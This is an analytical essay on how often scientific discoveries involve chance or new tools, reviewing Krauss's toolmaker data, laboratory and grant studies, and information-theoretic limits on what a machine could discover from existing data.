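| X-ray diffraction, 1912 | Locates atoms in crystals | Max von Laue, 33 | PhD; mathematics and physics | Under $1,000 |
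| Ultracentrifuge, 1924 | Separates tiny particles by spinning them | Theodor Svedberg, 40 | Professor; chemistry | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Modern statistics, 1925 | Designs experiments and analyses data | Ronald Fisher, 35 | Bachelor's degree; astronomy and mathematics | Under $1,000 |
| Particle accelerator, 1929 | Speeds up charged particles | Ernest Lawrence, 28 | Professor; physics and chemistry | About $470 |
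| Electrophoresis, 1930 | Separates charged molecules in a fluid | Arne Tiselius, 28 | PhD; chemistry | Under $1,000 |
| Electron microscope, 1933 | Magnifies with electrons instead of light | Ernst Ruska, 26 | Engineering degree; electrical engineering and physical sciences | About $2,800 |
| Partition chromatography, 1941 | Separates the substances in a mixture | Archer Martin and Richard Synge, 29 | PhD; physics, chemistry, physiology and biochemistry | Under $1,000 |
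| Nuclear magnetic resonance, 1946 | Probes molecules through their atomic nuclei | Felix Bloch and Edward Purcell, 38 | Professors; physics and electrical engineering | About $7,400 |
| Maser, 1954 | Produces concentrated microwaves; led to the laser | Charles Townes, 39 | Professor; physics and modern languages | About $5,900 |
| Polymerase chain reaction, 1985 | Copies DNA | Kary Mullis, 41 | PhD; biochemistry and chemistry | A few hundred dollars |

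The list is not a strict ranking. Krauss says the particle detector was a borderline case and that he chose PCR partly because it is more recent. Fisher's statistics never won a Nobel Prize.

According to Krauss, most of these people were trying to overcome the limits of an existing tool. Tiselius wanted to separate proteins in ways that Svedberg's ultracentrifuge could not, and Ruska wanted to see things too small for a light microscope. Townes is an exception, since he built the maser without a specific application in mind. Laue also fits badly, because he was a theorist trying to learn what X-rays were.

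The makers of the ten tools were 34 years old on average, compared with 39 for the people behind the other Nobel discoveries. Professors made four of the ten tools and 69 per cent of the other discoveries. Krauss credits eight of the tools to people with degrees in more than one field, compared with 54 per cent of the other discoveries, but he seems to include Fisher, for whom he lists only one degree.

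Some of the age difference may be due to when the discoveries were made. Nine of the ten tools date from 1912 to 1954, while the comparison group runs to 2022. Krauss has found elsewhere that discoverers have become older over time. A fairer comparison would match each toolmaker with other prizewinners of the same decade.

His evidence that toolmakers tend to be outsiders is weak. He stresses that almost two-thirds of the people behind the 149 method discoveries worked outside the world's top 50 universities, but his table implies that 62 per cent of Nobel discoverers other than the ten toolmakers did too, so the shares hardly differ. He also took the top 50 from a 2021 ranking, which is a poor guide to which universities were prominent in 1912.

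Krauss infers from the low costs that a resourceful person can make a major tool with simple materials, but the figures appear to cover mainly parts and supplies. For PCR, Krauss uses Mullis's remark that the technique needs only a test tube, some reagents and a source of heat. This leaves out the months in which a company paid Mullis and equipped his laboratory. Development could also be expensive. Lawrence's larger accelerators cost about $47,000 in 2025 prices, and Svedberg obtained about $124,000 to expand his work after building the first centrifuge.

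Krauss's method of choosing tools also favours cheap ones. A tool can contribute to four or more later prizes only if many researchers can obtain it, and few laboratories can build an instrument like LIGO.

### One discovery in six

Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) finds that about one in six of more than 750 major discoveries had a reported serendipitous moment, which would be about 127 of the 761. Krauss argues that new tools explain most of these surprises. He says an improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube revealed X-rays, and a new spectrograph, which splits starlight into its colours, revealed the first planet outside our solar system. According to Krauss, such discoveries come soon after the tool does, and other researchers could have made them with the same equipment.

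One in six is an estimate of how often a report of luck has survived. Scientists sometimes play down luck and sometimes exaggerate it, so the true share of discoveries that involved luck could be higher or lower.

Some of Krauss's examples support him better than others. The planet is a good example of a discovery that depended on a tool, because Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz needed a very precise spectrograph to measure the slight wobble it caused in its star. It is a weaker example of serendipity, because they were deliberately searching for small companions of stars when they found it in 1995. They were surprised, however, that it circled its star in about four days, far faster than most astronomers thought a giant planet could.

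Röntgen's discovery of X-rays was a surprise, but his equipment was ordinary. Others had produced X-rays years earlier without recognising them, so the equipment alone does not explain the discovery.

Krauss's explanation, that new tools made the discovery possible, probably also fits only some of the other famous accidents. Penzias and Wilson needed unusually sensitive equipment, and Warren benefited from flexible endoscopes, but Fleming used ordinary culture plates, and the conducting film came from using too much of a familiar catalyst.

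The time between a new tool and the discoveries that follow depends on how one dates the tool. In book extracts reposted on a website, Krauss gives the average gap as 30 years in the 1800s, 21 years in the first half of the twentieth century, 10 in the second half and 6 most recently. He also describes many discoveries as almost inevitable once the tool exists, such as capillaries in 1661, cells in 1665 and bacteria in 1674. But microscopes date from about 1600. The gap for bacteria is more than 70 years if one counts from the first microscope, and very short if one counts from the much better lenses that Antonie van Leeuwenhoek made. A researcher who always counts from the latest improvement will find a short gap for almost every discovery.

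Pievani draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of science, arguing that the discoveries with the greatest impact are more likely to be serendipitous. Pievani thinks established scientists tend to make predictable discoveries close to what they already know, while unknown scientists may see farther. Krauss's own ten toolmakers, most of them not yet prominent, would fit that argument quite well.

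### Other counts of chance

Other researchers have counted chance discoveries and obtained figures from 8 per cent to about a third. Campanario (1996), in *Using 'Citation Classics' to study the incidence of serendipity in scientific discovery*, analysed 205 short commentaries in which scientists explained how they came to write a paper that was among the 400 most cited. According to McCay-Peet and Wells (2017), 17 of the commentaries, or 8.3 per cent, mentioned chance or luck. Only one or two per cent used the word "serendipity", so a search for that word would have missed most of the cases.

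Prize-winning discoveries do not always produce the most cited papers. Nature's *The top 100 papers* notes that the papers announcing the double helix, high-temperature superconductors and the accelerating universe rank far below the 100 most cited, though all three discoveries won prizes.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton cites a higher figure in *Scientific Creativity* (2021), drawing on the philosopher Paul Thagard's analysis of 100 breakthrough discoveries, about 25 per cent of which relied on chance. Other writers cite *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery* (Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson, 2012) for a rate of chance discovery of about a third among cancer drugs. Times Higher Education mentions estimates of up to 50 per cent for scientific discoveries in general, but attributes them only to "some observers", so they deserve little weight.

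| Count | What the researchers examined | Share involving chance |
|---|---|---|
| Campanario | 205 commentaries on highly cited papers | 8.3% |
| *Predictable serendipity* | More than 750 major discoveries | About 17% |
| Thagard, cited by Simonton | 100 breakthrough discoveries | About 25% |
| Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues | Anticancer drugs | About a third |
| Nine science prizes, 2024 to 2026 | Findings that surprised the researchers | 11%, or up to 56% with the doubtful cases |

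In the first three rows, the share rises with the fame of the discoveries. Pievani would expect this if luck contributes more to greater discoveries. But the rise could also occur because biographers and journalists examine famous discoveries more closely and have more reason to repeat stories of lucky accidents. The figures fit both explanations. Sampling error alone probably does not explain the gap between Campanario and Krauss, since with 17 cases out of 205 the underlying rate is plausibly between about 5 and 13 per cent.

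In *Cosmic Discovery* (1981), the astrophysicist Martin Harwit listed 43 kinds of astronomical phenomena and traced how people had found each one. He concluded that chance discoveries were frequent and that the most important discoveries usually came soon after someone first observed the sky with a new technique. He also thought that researchers soon made most of the discoveries a new instrument allowed. His conclusions support Krauss for astronomy, where researchers can rarely experiment and often learn by building a better detector. It is less clear that they apply to chemistry or medicine.

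Kuhn suggested distinguishing between discoveries of things that theory had already predicted, such as the neutrino, and discoveries of things that accepted theory gave no reason to expect, such as X-rays. None of these percentages captures that distinction. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) examines 53 years of physics prizes and concludes that the discoveries fit it. This is evidence that both kinds exist among modern prizes, not another estimate of how common surprises are.

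### Why the definition changes the figure

Researchers have to decide which part of a discovery must involve luck. Suppose that a discovery takes five steps and that chance intervenes in 4 per cent of steps. If only the decisive step counts, chance plays a part in 4 per cent of discoveries. If any step counts, the figure is 1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup>, or about 18 per cent. That difference is larger than the one between Campanario's and Krauss's figures, even though the events are the same in both counts.

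The same problem affects real cases such as conducting polymers and RNA interference. Both discoveries began with a mistake or a surprise, but the decisive experiments were planned, so they count as serendipitous only if one considers the whole history rather than just the decisive experiment. A researcher who follows Walpole's strict definition will also count fewer cases than one who accepts all four of Yaqub's types.

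Surprise is also different from chance. Simonton defines the creativity of an idea, for the person who has it, as

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*),

where *p* is the probability that the idea occurs to the person at the start, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person knows in advance about its usefulness. Each runs from 0 to 1. In his example, an idea with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.32. If the person already knows that the idea will work, *v* is 1 and the score is zero.

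On this definition, every creative discovery contains some surprise, because the discoverer could not have been certain that it would work. A careful, planned experiment can therefore produce a surprising result without any accident. A researcher who counts surprises will get a much higher figure than one who counts accidents in the same discoveries.

### The missing comparison group

To show that new tools raise the chance of a major discovery, we need to know how often ordinary research uses them. Krauss compares some prize-winning discoveries with others, and Nobel discoveries with other famous ones, but not with the many papers that led to nothing remarkable.

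An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that 90 per cent of prize-winning work used a new tool. The odds are then 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. If *b* is the share of ordinary work that used one, the odds ratio is

9 ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

| Prize-winning work using a new tool | Ordinary work using a new tool | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 9 ÷ 0.43 = 21 |
| 90% | 80% | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 |

An odds ratio of 21 would be very strong evidence of a connection, while one of 2.25 would be modest and might come from other differences between the two groups. Both rows use the same figure for prize-winning work, so further research on prizewinners could not show which row is right.

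Krauss's loose rule for what counts as using a new tool makes the second row more plausible than it may seem. Ordinary scientists also have to do something new to publish, and they often do so by being the first to apply a recent method to their problem. A biologist who runs a new statistical program on data about a little-studied beetle might well count as using a new tool. If nearly all research does, a high figure among prizewinners means very little.

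In the reposted extracts, Krauss goes further and says that every paper announcing a discovery relied on a new method or tool. This would weaken his explanation of serendipity, because the one in six discoveries that involved a lucky moment would have used new tools no more often than the rest. New tools might have been necessary for all the discoveries, but they could not explain why only some were surprises.

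Krauss could reply that a necessary condition is still important. Astronomers could not have found that planet by the wobble of its star until spectrographs were precise enough. He is right about this, and no comparison group is needed to show it, but it shows only that the discovery needed the tool. To judge whether building tools is a good way to get discoveries, one has to count how many of the tools built led to any.

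A dataset of successful discoveries cannot show how often new tools lead to discoveries, because it omits the tools that yielded nothing. Krauss acknowledges that many new methods are not useful enough to survive, and that we see only those that reach publication. Weber's bars, the similar detectors that followed them and the first version of LIGO produced no confirmed signal. A dataset built from prizes counts the improved LIGO as a success for new tools but omits these earlier detectors.

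Even a strong connection might not mean that the instrument caused the discovery. Able, ambitious or well-funded scientists may get new instruments first, and they might have made more discoveries anyway. Sometimes scientists build an instrument because they expect the discovery, as they did with LIGO.

Krauss could partly solve the problem by matching each prize-winning paper with several ordinary papers from the same field and year. Readers who did not know which papers had won could then apply his rule to all of them. This would supply the missing figure for ordinary work, but it would still omit tools that never led to a paper. Including those tools would require a list of instruments compiled when their makers received funding, before anyone knew which would succeed.

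### What "predictable" means

Krauss describes serendipity as predictable. He seems to mean that researchers with a major new tool can expect to discover something, though they can't predict what. He says the likelihood of new discoveries rises sharply after someone develops a major tool, and a chapter title in his book describes unexpected discoveries as becoming possible and highly likely.

Harwit tried to estimate how many astronomical phenomena remained undiscovered from how often people had found the same one in two quite different ways. The more often independent methods turn up the same phenomena, the fewer there probably are left to find. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Harwit's method could suggest that a new kind of telescope was worth building, but not what astronomers would discover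 with it.

Predicting what someone will find usually takes a theory, which physicists had for gravitational waves but not for X-rays. A machine with no laboratory could help predict discoveries by working out what a theory implies or by identifying measurements that nobody has made.

Even a good predictor of discovery may be of little use for judging a single project. If there are 10,000 ordinary studies for every one that wins a prize, and the odds ratio is 21, as in the more favourable row of the invented example, a study with a new tool has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of winning, compared with 1 in 70,000 for a study without one. That difference should matter a great deal to a funder with thousands of projects, but any one scientist with a new tool is still very unlikely to win.

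Krauss has proposed many combinations of tools that he thinks hold promise, such as chromatography with machine learning, but he gives no dates or probabilities, so no one can check his proposals. A fair test of his claim would be to list new tools as they appear, estimate each one's chance of producing a major discovery within ten years, and make the same forecast for similarly funded work with older tools.

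## Studies of laboratories, grants and access to tools

Prize histories start from a success and work backwards. To learn how often surprises occur and how many lead nowhere, researchers have to observe scientific work before its outcome is known. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar did this in the early 1990s, during a sabbatical year at Stanford, according to The Transmitter's *In memoriam*.

### A year in biology laboratories

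For *How scientists think*, Dunbar chose four molecular biology laboratories whose leaders were known for innovative work. He spent the first four months getting to know the staff and concluded that many of their new ideas arose in the weekly laboratory meeting. He then interviewed the presenting scientist before each meeting, recorded the meeting, and interviewed the scientist again afterwards. He needed the recordings because the scientists often could not remember the steps that had led to an idea. If they forgot these steps within months, laureates may also misremember accidents from decades earlier.

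Dunbar picked projects that had just started or were about to start, so his sample includes failures. In one laboratory, two of the four projects led to discoveries, one failed and one made little progress. Of the two projects he analysed in another laboratory, one produced two publications without reaching its goal, and the other made almost no progress. These were leading laboratories, so ordinary ones probably have more failures.

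*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, including Dunbar, 2004) gives the fullest count of unexpected results. It covers 12 meetings from three laboratories, in which scientists discussed 165 experiments and 417 results. Of these results, 223 (53 per cent) were inconsistent with the scientists' predictions.

The scientists at first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 inconsistent results, suspecting the wrong incubation temperature, for example, and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They followed up 154 of the 223 results, and 84 appeared again. The scientists were then much more willing to change their theories. They gave theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84 and still blamed the method for 33.

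Blaming the method first was a sensible policy, since 70 of the 154 surprises did not recur. *The Cycle of Doubt* (Woo and Walsh, 2025) describes how many ordinary steps can go wrong, from preparing samples to operating instruments. But the policy may also have led the scientists to miss real effects. They apparently did not follow up the other 69 surprises, and these figures don't show how many of those were real.

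Fugelsang and colleagues' share of more than half is far higher than Krauss's one in six, but they counted any result that differed from a prediction, whereas Krauss counted famous discoveries with a reported stroke of luck. Most of the results that differed from a prediction came from planned experiments and involved no accident.

The share of unexpected results also depends on whether one counts experiments without a prediction. In a separate count, Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker examined four meetings at one laboratory and found 22 expected results, 18 unexpected ones and 30 from exploratory experiments, which the scientists had run to see what would happen. The unexpected results were 26 per cent of the total, or 45 per cent of those for which the scientists had made a prediction. Baker and Dunbar chose this laboratory because it had produced many expected and unexpected findings,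 so neither figure is a good estimate for biology as a whole.

### When scientists pursue a surprise

At those four meetings, the 18 unexpected findings prompted 176 exchanges among the scientists, about ten each, while the 22 expected findings prompted 23, about one each. Eight of the unexpected findings were in the predicted direction but differed in size, and four of those led to new hypotheses. The other ten differed in kind from the predictions, and eight of them led to new hypotheses.

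Whether scientists pursued a surprise depended partly on what it contradicted. Early in a project, they pursued surprises that conflicted with a core assumption of the field and ignored those that conflicted only with an auxiliary assumption they had adopted to get the experiment working. Late in a project, they pursued both. Anyone who writes software to look for surprises will have to make a similar choice about which to pursue, because a new experiment can go wrong in many uninteresting ways.

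Colleagues also influenced how researchers interpreted their results. At one meeting, a researcher drew 11 conclusions from five sets of findings about HIV, and the others narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. Laboratories run control experiments with known outcomes to help show whether an odd result comes from a faulty procedure. Dunbar told Times Higher Education that stories of accidental discovery contained some truth but also a great deal of myth, and that laboratories had developed fairly sophisticated ways of handling the unexpected.

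Existing data helped too, even in the early 1990s. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two came from outside biology. Of the 57 analogies to other organisms, 31 came from computer searches. A scientist would sequence a gene in the laboratory, search a database for a similar gene in another organism, and hypothesize from the match that the two genes might do the same job.

To see whether repetition itself changes people's minds, Fugelsang and colleagues ran an experiment with 32 students. Each student saw records of patients who had taken a red or a blue pill, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness. The experimenters set the strength of the evidence as

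Δ*P* = *P*(happy | red pill) − *P*(happy | blue pill),

which was either 0.7 or 0.3. When the students had read a plausible biological reason for the red pill to work, they rated it 2.03 points higher on the strong evidence than on the weak. When they had read an implausible reason, the difference was only 1.27 points. In other words, they discounted good evidence for a theory they found unlikely. This effect was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40.

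With so few students, the lack of a significant effect at 40 patients does not prove that the bias had gone. The students also had no stake in the theory, whereas a scientist may have spent years on one. Still, in both the experiment and the laboratory recordings, people resisted a surprise at first and became more willing to accept it as it recurred. That is a problem for discoveries that depend on an event that is hard to repeat, such as a particular mould landing on a particular plate.

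### Grants and the papers they produced

Three laboratories are too few to show how often research produces results outside its original aim. This has been a political question in the United States since 1945, when Vannevar Bush argued that medical progress often comes from remote and unexpected sources. If he was right, there is less reason to divide research money according to how much harm each disease does. In an early outline of their work, Sampat and Yaqub proposed to treat serendipity as "a hypothesis, not a fact" and test it by comparing the diseases named in grants with those in the resulting papers and drugs.

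Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, compared the categories of papers with those of their grants. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) assigns each grant to categories, such as a disease or a field of research, but does not do this for papers. The researchers therefore trained a program on grant summaries and their NIH categories, then used it to assign categories to papers based on their summaries. They called a category unexpected if the paper had it and the grant did not.

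They applied this method to 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016. Some categories nearly duplicate each other, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the researchers repeated the count with the categories grouped into 32 clusters. The program assigns some categories wrongly, so they also estimated how far the totals would fall if they removed unexpected categories at the same rate.

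| Measure | Original categories | Similar categories merged |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one category absent from the grant | 70% | 58% |
| The same, after allowing for wrongly assigned categories | 66% | 55% |
| Average share of a paper's categories absent from the grant | 40% | 33% |
| The same, after allowing for wrongly assigned categories | 35% | 30% |
| Papers with no category in common with the grant | 13% | 11% |

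Huxley's popular article *THE RANDOM WORLD* gives the 70, 58 and 33 per cent figures correctly but misdescribes the last two. It reports that 58 per cent of the papers contained outcomes nobody had anticipated and that about a third of findings were unexpected. The 33 per cent figure is a share of category labels, not of findings. If one of a paper's three labels is missing from the grant, its share is one third, even if the paper reports a single result that everyone predicted.

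A new category does not mean anyone was surprised. A cancer researcher might have planned from the start to try a method on diabetic mice without mentioning diabetes in the grant summary. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators.

The method of counting papers may also raise the figures. The often-quoted total of 1.2 million publications is the number of grant-paper pairs. It covers only 715,961 different papers, because several grants can support the same one. Suppose a cancer grant and a diabetes grant both support a paper on how the two diseases are linked. Diabetes then counts as unexpected for the cancer grant, and cancer for the diabetes grant, even if the work went as planned.

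The labels seem fairly sound. The researchers took 40 disease grants at random with one paper from each, and two experts classified the summaries by hand without knowing which grant went with which paper, leaving 38 usable pairs. The program had found an unexpected disease in 19 of these, and the experts agreed on 18. It had found none in the other 19, but the experts judged that four did have one. The program may miss some changes of subject and wrongly report others, though 38 pairs are too few to estimate how many.

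The comparison also misses all discoveries of Yaqub's Mertonian type. A grant and a paper on Cade's lithium work would both have been about mania, so comparing their subjects could not have revealed the surprise. So although the 58 per cent is a reasonable measure of how often funded research spreads beyond its stated subject, it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on serendipity.

Aslan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay and others that also suggests this spread is real. Azoulay's team estimated the effect of NIH funding on private companies' patents and found that more than half of the resulting patents were outside the disease area of the original funding.

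How funders should respond is less clear. Bush's argument implies that targeted research should produce fewer unexpected results. Papers from grants for research on a disease had a slightly smaller share of unexpected categories, by about 3 percentage points after adjusting for other differences. But grants that answered an NIH request for work on a specific topic were about 4 points more likely than others to produce a paper with an unexpected category. Huxley reports that Yaqub favours larger and longer grants, but the regression results only weakly support this. An extra million dollars was associated with an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points in the chance of an unexpected category, and each extra year between grant and paper with an increase of about 0.9 points.

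Unexpected categories were also about as common among influential papers as among papers overall. When the researchers looked only at the most cited 10, 5 or 1 per cent of papers, their main figures changed by at most 1.4 per cent. If straying from the original subject often led to important work, one would expect it to be more common among highly cited papers. Citations are an imperfect guide to importance, but this result weakens the use of the 58 per cent figure as evidence that surprises drive progress.

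### Asking the scientists themselves

Aslan and colleagues suggest using interviews and surveys to find out what investigators really expected. An earlier study had already surveyed scientists on how their research came about. *Knowledge Creation Process in Science* (Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues, 2011) presents that study's results from about 2,100 scientists in Japan and 2,300 in the United States, who answered questions about the project behind one of their published papers. Because scientists know what their team was trying to do, such a survey can detect discoveries like Cade's, which a comparison of categories cannot.

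In *Management of Science, Serendipity, and Research Performance*, Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu (2013) used the survey to compare projects in which a leading scientist was also the manager with projects that separated the two roles. Projects with separate managers produced more papers, but those that combined the roles produced papers of higher quality. They attribute the difference in quality to the freedom a team has to pursue serendipitous findings when its manager also does the research. That seems plausible, since someone who understands an odd result can better judge whether it justifies a change of plan.

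In the version published in 2015, Murayama and colleagues also asked whether pursuing serendipity leads to better results. A survey has trouble answering this because able scientists may both notice more surprises and publish better papers, and because a surprise that turns out well is easier to remember than one that leads nowhere. The survey also began with published papers, so it missed projects that produced none. Dunbar's recordings do not have these problems, but they cover far fewer projects.

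### When access to a tool changes

None of this work shows what happens to research when scientists get a new tool. The ideal test would give the tool to randomly chosen laboratories. Economists have looked for events close to this, in which a tool suddenly became cheaper or easier to obtain for reasons unrelated to any particular scientist's prospects.

They then compare the change in the affected research with the change in similar research that the event did not affect:

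effect = (*T*<sub>after</sub> − *T*<sub>before</sub>) − (*C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>),

where *T* is the output of the affected group and *C* that of the comparison group. If one rose from 10 papers a year to 14 while the other rose from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be three papers a year. Subtracting the second change removes anything that raised output in both groups, such as a larger research budget.

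Florenta Teodoridis used the Microsoft Kinect in this way in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018). Microsoft released the Kinect in 2010 as a motion sensor for video games. Hobbyists quickly worked out how to connect it to an ordinary computer, which gave researchers a cheap substitute for expensive equipment. Neither Microsoft nor the hobbyists were responding to a coming breakthrough in academic research, so for researchers the timing was close to accidental. Teodoridis compared motion-sensing research with other research in related fields before and after the release, and studied how the cheaper tool changed the mix of specialists and generalists who worked together.

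In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), the economist Fiona Murray and her colleagues studied how easier access to genetically engineered mice affected later research. DuPont controlled the patent rights to the OncoMouse, which carries a gene that makes it prone to cancer, and to Cre-lox, a technology that lets researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. In the late 1990s NIH reached agreements with DuPont that made it much easier for academic scientists to use both. The researchers compared later work based on OncoMouse and Cre-lox mice with work on other laboratory mice that the agreements did not cover. They found that easier access brought in new researchers and led to a wider variety of research, without reducing the number of new engineered mice that scientists created.

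These comparisons are stronger evidence of cause than counts of prizes. Unlike Krauss, who began with successes, Murray and her colleagues began with the mice and followed what came afterwards, whether or not it was important. They also had a comparison group, and the change in access did not depend on which laboratories were already the most able or best funded.

The method still assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths if access had not changed. But NIH may have pressed DuPont for an agreement because demand for these mice was already growing faster than demand for others. The change in access may also have affected the comparison group. If some scientists switched from the comparison mice to the newly available ones, research on the comparison mice would have fallen, and the difference between the groups would overstate the total gain.

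Both events also made an existing tool easier to obtain. The mice and the motion sensor already worked, and someone had already paid to develop them. The results can therefore help a funder decide whether to buy more of a proven instrument, but they are little help in deciding whether to build an untried one. Both studies measured ordinary publications and collaborations. More varied research may give scientists more chances of a major discovery, but neither study followed enough work for long enough to count discoveries on the scale of a Nobel Prize.

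## Arguments about what can be discovered without new measurements

The scientists in these studies could run experiments, but a machine with no laboratory cannot. Such a machine could still discover a good deal from existing data. A theorem limits what any machine, however intelligent, can learn from those data, but the theorem doesn't show that people have already learned all of it.

### The information argument

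Suppose that *U* is something unknown, such as whether a mould's product is safe to inject, and that *D* is all the data anyone has recorded. A machine computes a result *R* from *D*, perhaps a prediction or a theory. Since the machine has no other contact with *U*, anything that *R* reveals about *U* must have come through *D*. The data-processing inequality then applies:

*I*(*U*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*U*; *D*).

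Here *I*(*U*; *D*) is the mutual information between *U* and *D*, the average number of bits by which knowing *D* reduces uncertainty about *U*. Processing *D* can lose some of this information, but no processing can add to it. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026) compares trying to add information this way to torturing a witness who knows nothing about the crime.

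Bayes' rule shows what this means for choosing between two hypotheses, *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub>:

new odds = old odds × *P*(*D* | *H*<sub>1</sub>) / *P*(*D* | *H*<sub>2</sub>).

If the odds start even and both hypotheses fit the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, however long the machine thinks. A new measurement with a result 20 times more likely under the first hypothesis than under the second changes the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent. The machine could break the tie without a measurement by preferring the simpler hypothesis, but that preference belongs in the starting odds because it doesn't come from the data.

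Physicists meet this limit in practice. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) explains that CERN's largest collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and an automatic system has microseconds to decide which ones to keep. No later analysis can recover the discarded data. In cosmology, some quite different combinations of the universe's properties would produce nearly the same results in a given survey, so physicists need a second kind of observation to tell them apart. A detector's resolution also limits precision. If it leaves an uncertainty of 5 per cent, reducing the statistical uncertainty to 0.1 per cent still leaves a combined uncertainty of √(5² + 0.1²), or about 5 per cent.

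### Information that nobody has extracted

The inequality compares a result with everything the data contain, but scientists have extracted only part of that. In 1964, for example, the evidence for the microwave background was scattered over three papers, and nobody had put it together. The inequality also ignores how much computation an analysis needs, which matters a great deal to any real scientist or machine.

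*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games better than any person. It was given only the rules, with no human games to study, and learned by playing against itself. The rules are short and already determine which moves are best, so the training produced almost no information in the theorem's sense. But it produced a lot for anyone who cannot search every possible game. The same is true of mathematics, where the axioms already imply everything that mathematicians will prove from them.

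One of their experiments shows that computing can extract all the information in an input but can't supply what is missing from it. The researchers took rows of 32 random bits, applied a simple rule to each row four times, and trained a language model to predict the result. They hid the first *h* bits of the starting row from the model. The computing power it needed grew exponentially with *h*, as it would if the model had to try all 2<sup>*h*</sup> ways of filling the gap. Even with that computing power, its predictions still had *h* bits of uncertainty, the same number of bits the researchers had hidden.

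The best examples of valuable information in existing knowledge come from theoretical physics. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that was consistent with both quantum mechanics and relativity. In relativity, a particle's energy *E*, momentum *p* and mass *m* satisfy *E*² = *p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴, so

*E* = ±√(*p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴).

Dirac could not discard the negative energies. In 1931 he proposed that they implied a particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge, now called the positron. Carl Anderson photographed its track in a cloud chamber the next year, although he was not looking for it. Theorists also predicted the Higgs boson long before CERN detected it. Neither prediction violates the inequality, because each worked out a new consequence of a theory that earlier measurements had supported.

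But successful predictions are easier to remember than failed ones. In the same 1931 paper, Dirac argued that isolated magnetic poles could exist, and nobody has confirmed one in the 95 years since. He made both proposals with the same care, and only measurement has shown a difference between them. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and is generally optimistic about AI, makes a similar point about physics today in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

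### How much a falling apple could reveal

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how much information a small amount of data contains. In his short story *That Alien Message*, stars all over the sky brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that people on Earth read as bits. Over about seven weeks they receive some 4.2 million bits, which form a grid, and they then have ten years to think before the next grid arrives. They work out that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and they begin to infer the physics of that space. To avoid fooling themselves, they show students only the first 32 rows and test whether the students' theories predict the other 224. The people in the story represent an AI, and the slow, rather unintelligent aliens who sent the message represent us.

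Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that there is a limit to how much can be inferred from data, since each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Picking one hypothesis out of a billion equally likely ones therefore takes at least 30 bits. But one webcam frame contains millions of bits, so he thinks the limit is far above what people achieve.

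The blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, objects that most of those bits are irrelevant. A picture taken with the lens cap on has as many pixels as any other. To learn from the video that masses attract each other, the machine would have to see this happen between two apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of two or three trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. Even in a perfect vacuum, each apple would move only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, apparently because of a slip, but the conclusion is the same.)

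Many other theories would fit the same frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's theory requires an unseen object about ten trillion trillion times as massive as anything in view, so a machine that ranked theories by simplicity would probably rank the correct one low. titotal invited readers to look for general relativity in two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass. Both were computer graphics made by software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor general relativity.

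titotal is right about the webcam, but attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky said that the machine would have general relativity on its list, perhaps below Newton's theory, and titotal takes this to mean that it would consider the theory fairly likely. A long enough list will contain almost anything, so the weaker claim may be true without being very useful.

A machine with access to a library would be in a far better position to make discoveries than one with only a webcam. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 without making any new measurements. He relied on existing physics and on a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers had known about since 1859. His theory accounted for the discrepancy almost exactly. A machine that had read everything in print by then might have done the same, but only because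 astronomers had already spent many years observing the planets.

### Proposing a discovery and establishing it

The case of Mercury also shows that existing data can help to establish a theory as well as suggest one, provided that nobody adjusted the theory to fit them. The people in Yudkowsky's story guarded against such adjustment by keeping back 224 rows.

Old data become a weaker test as a machine checks more theories against them. Suppose a wrong theory has a 1 per cent chance of passing a check against stored data by luck. A physicist who proposes three theories in a career can put some trust in a pass. If a machine proposes a thousand theories and all of them are wrong, about ten will still pass. A machine that proposes many theories therefore needs new measurements more than the physicist does, unless it also gets much better at discarding bad theories before the test.

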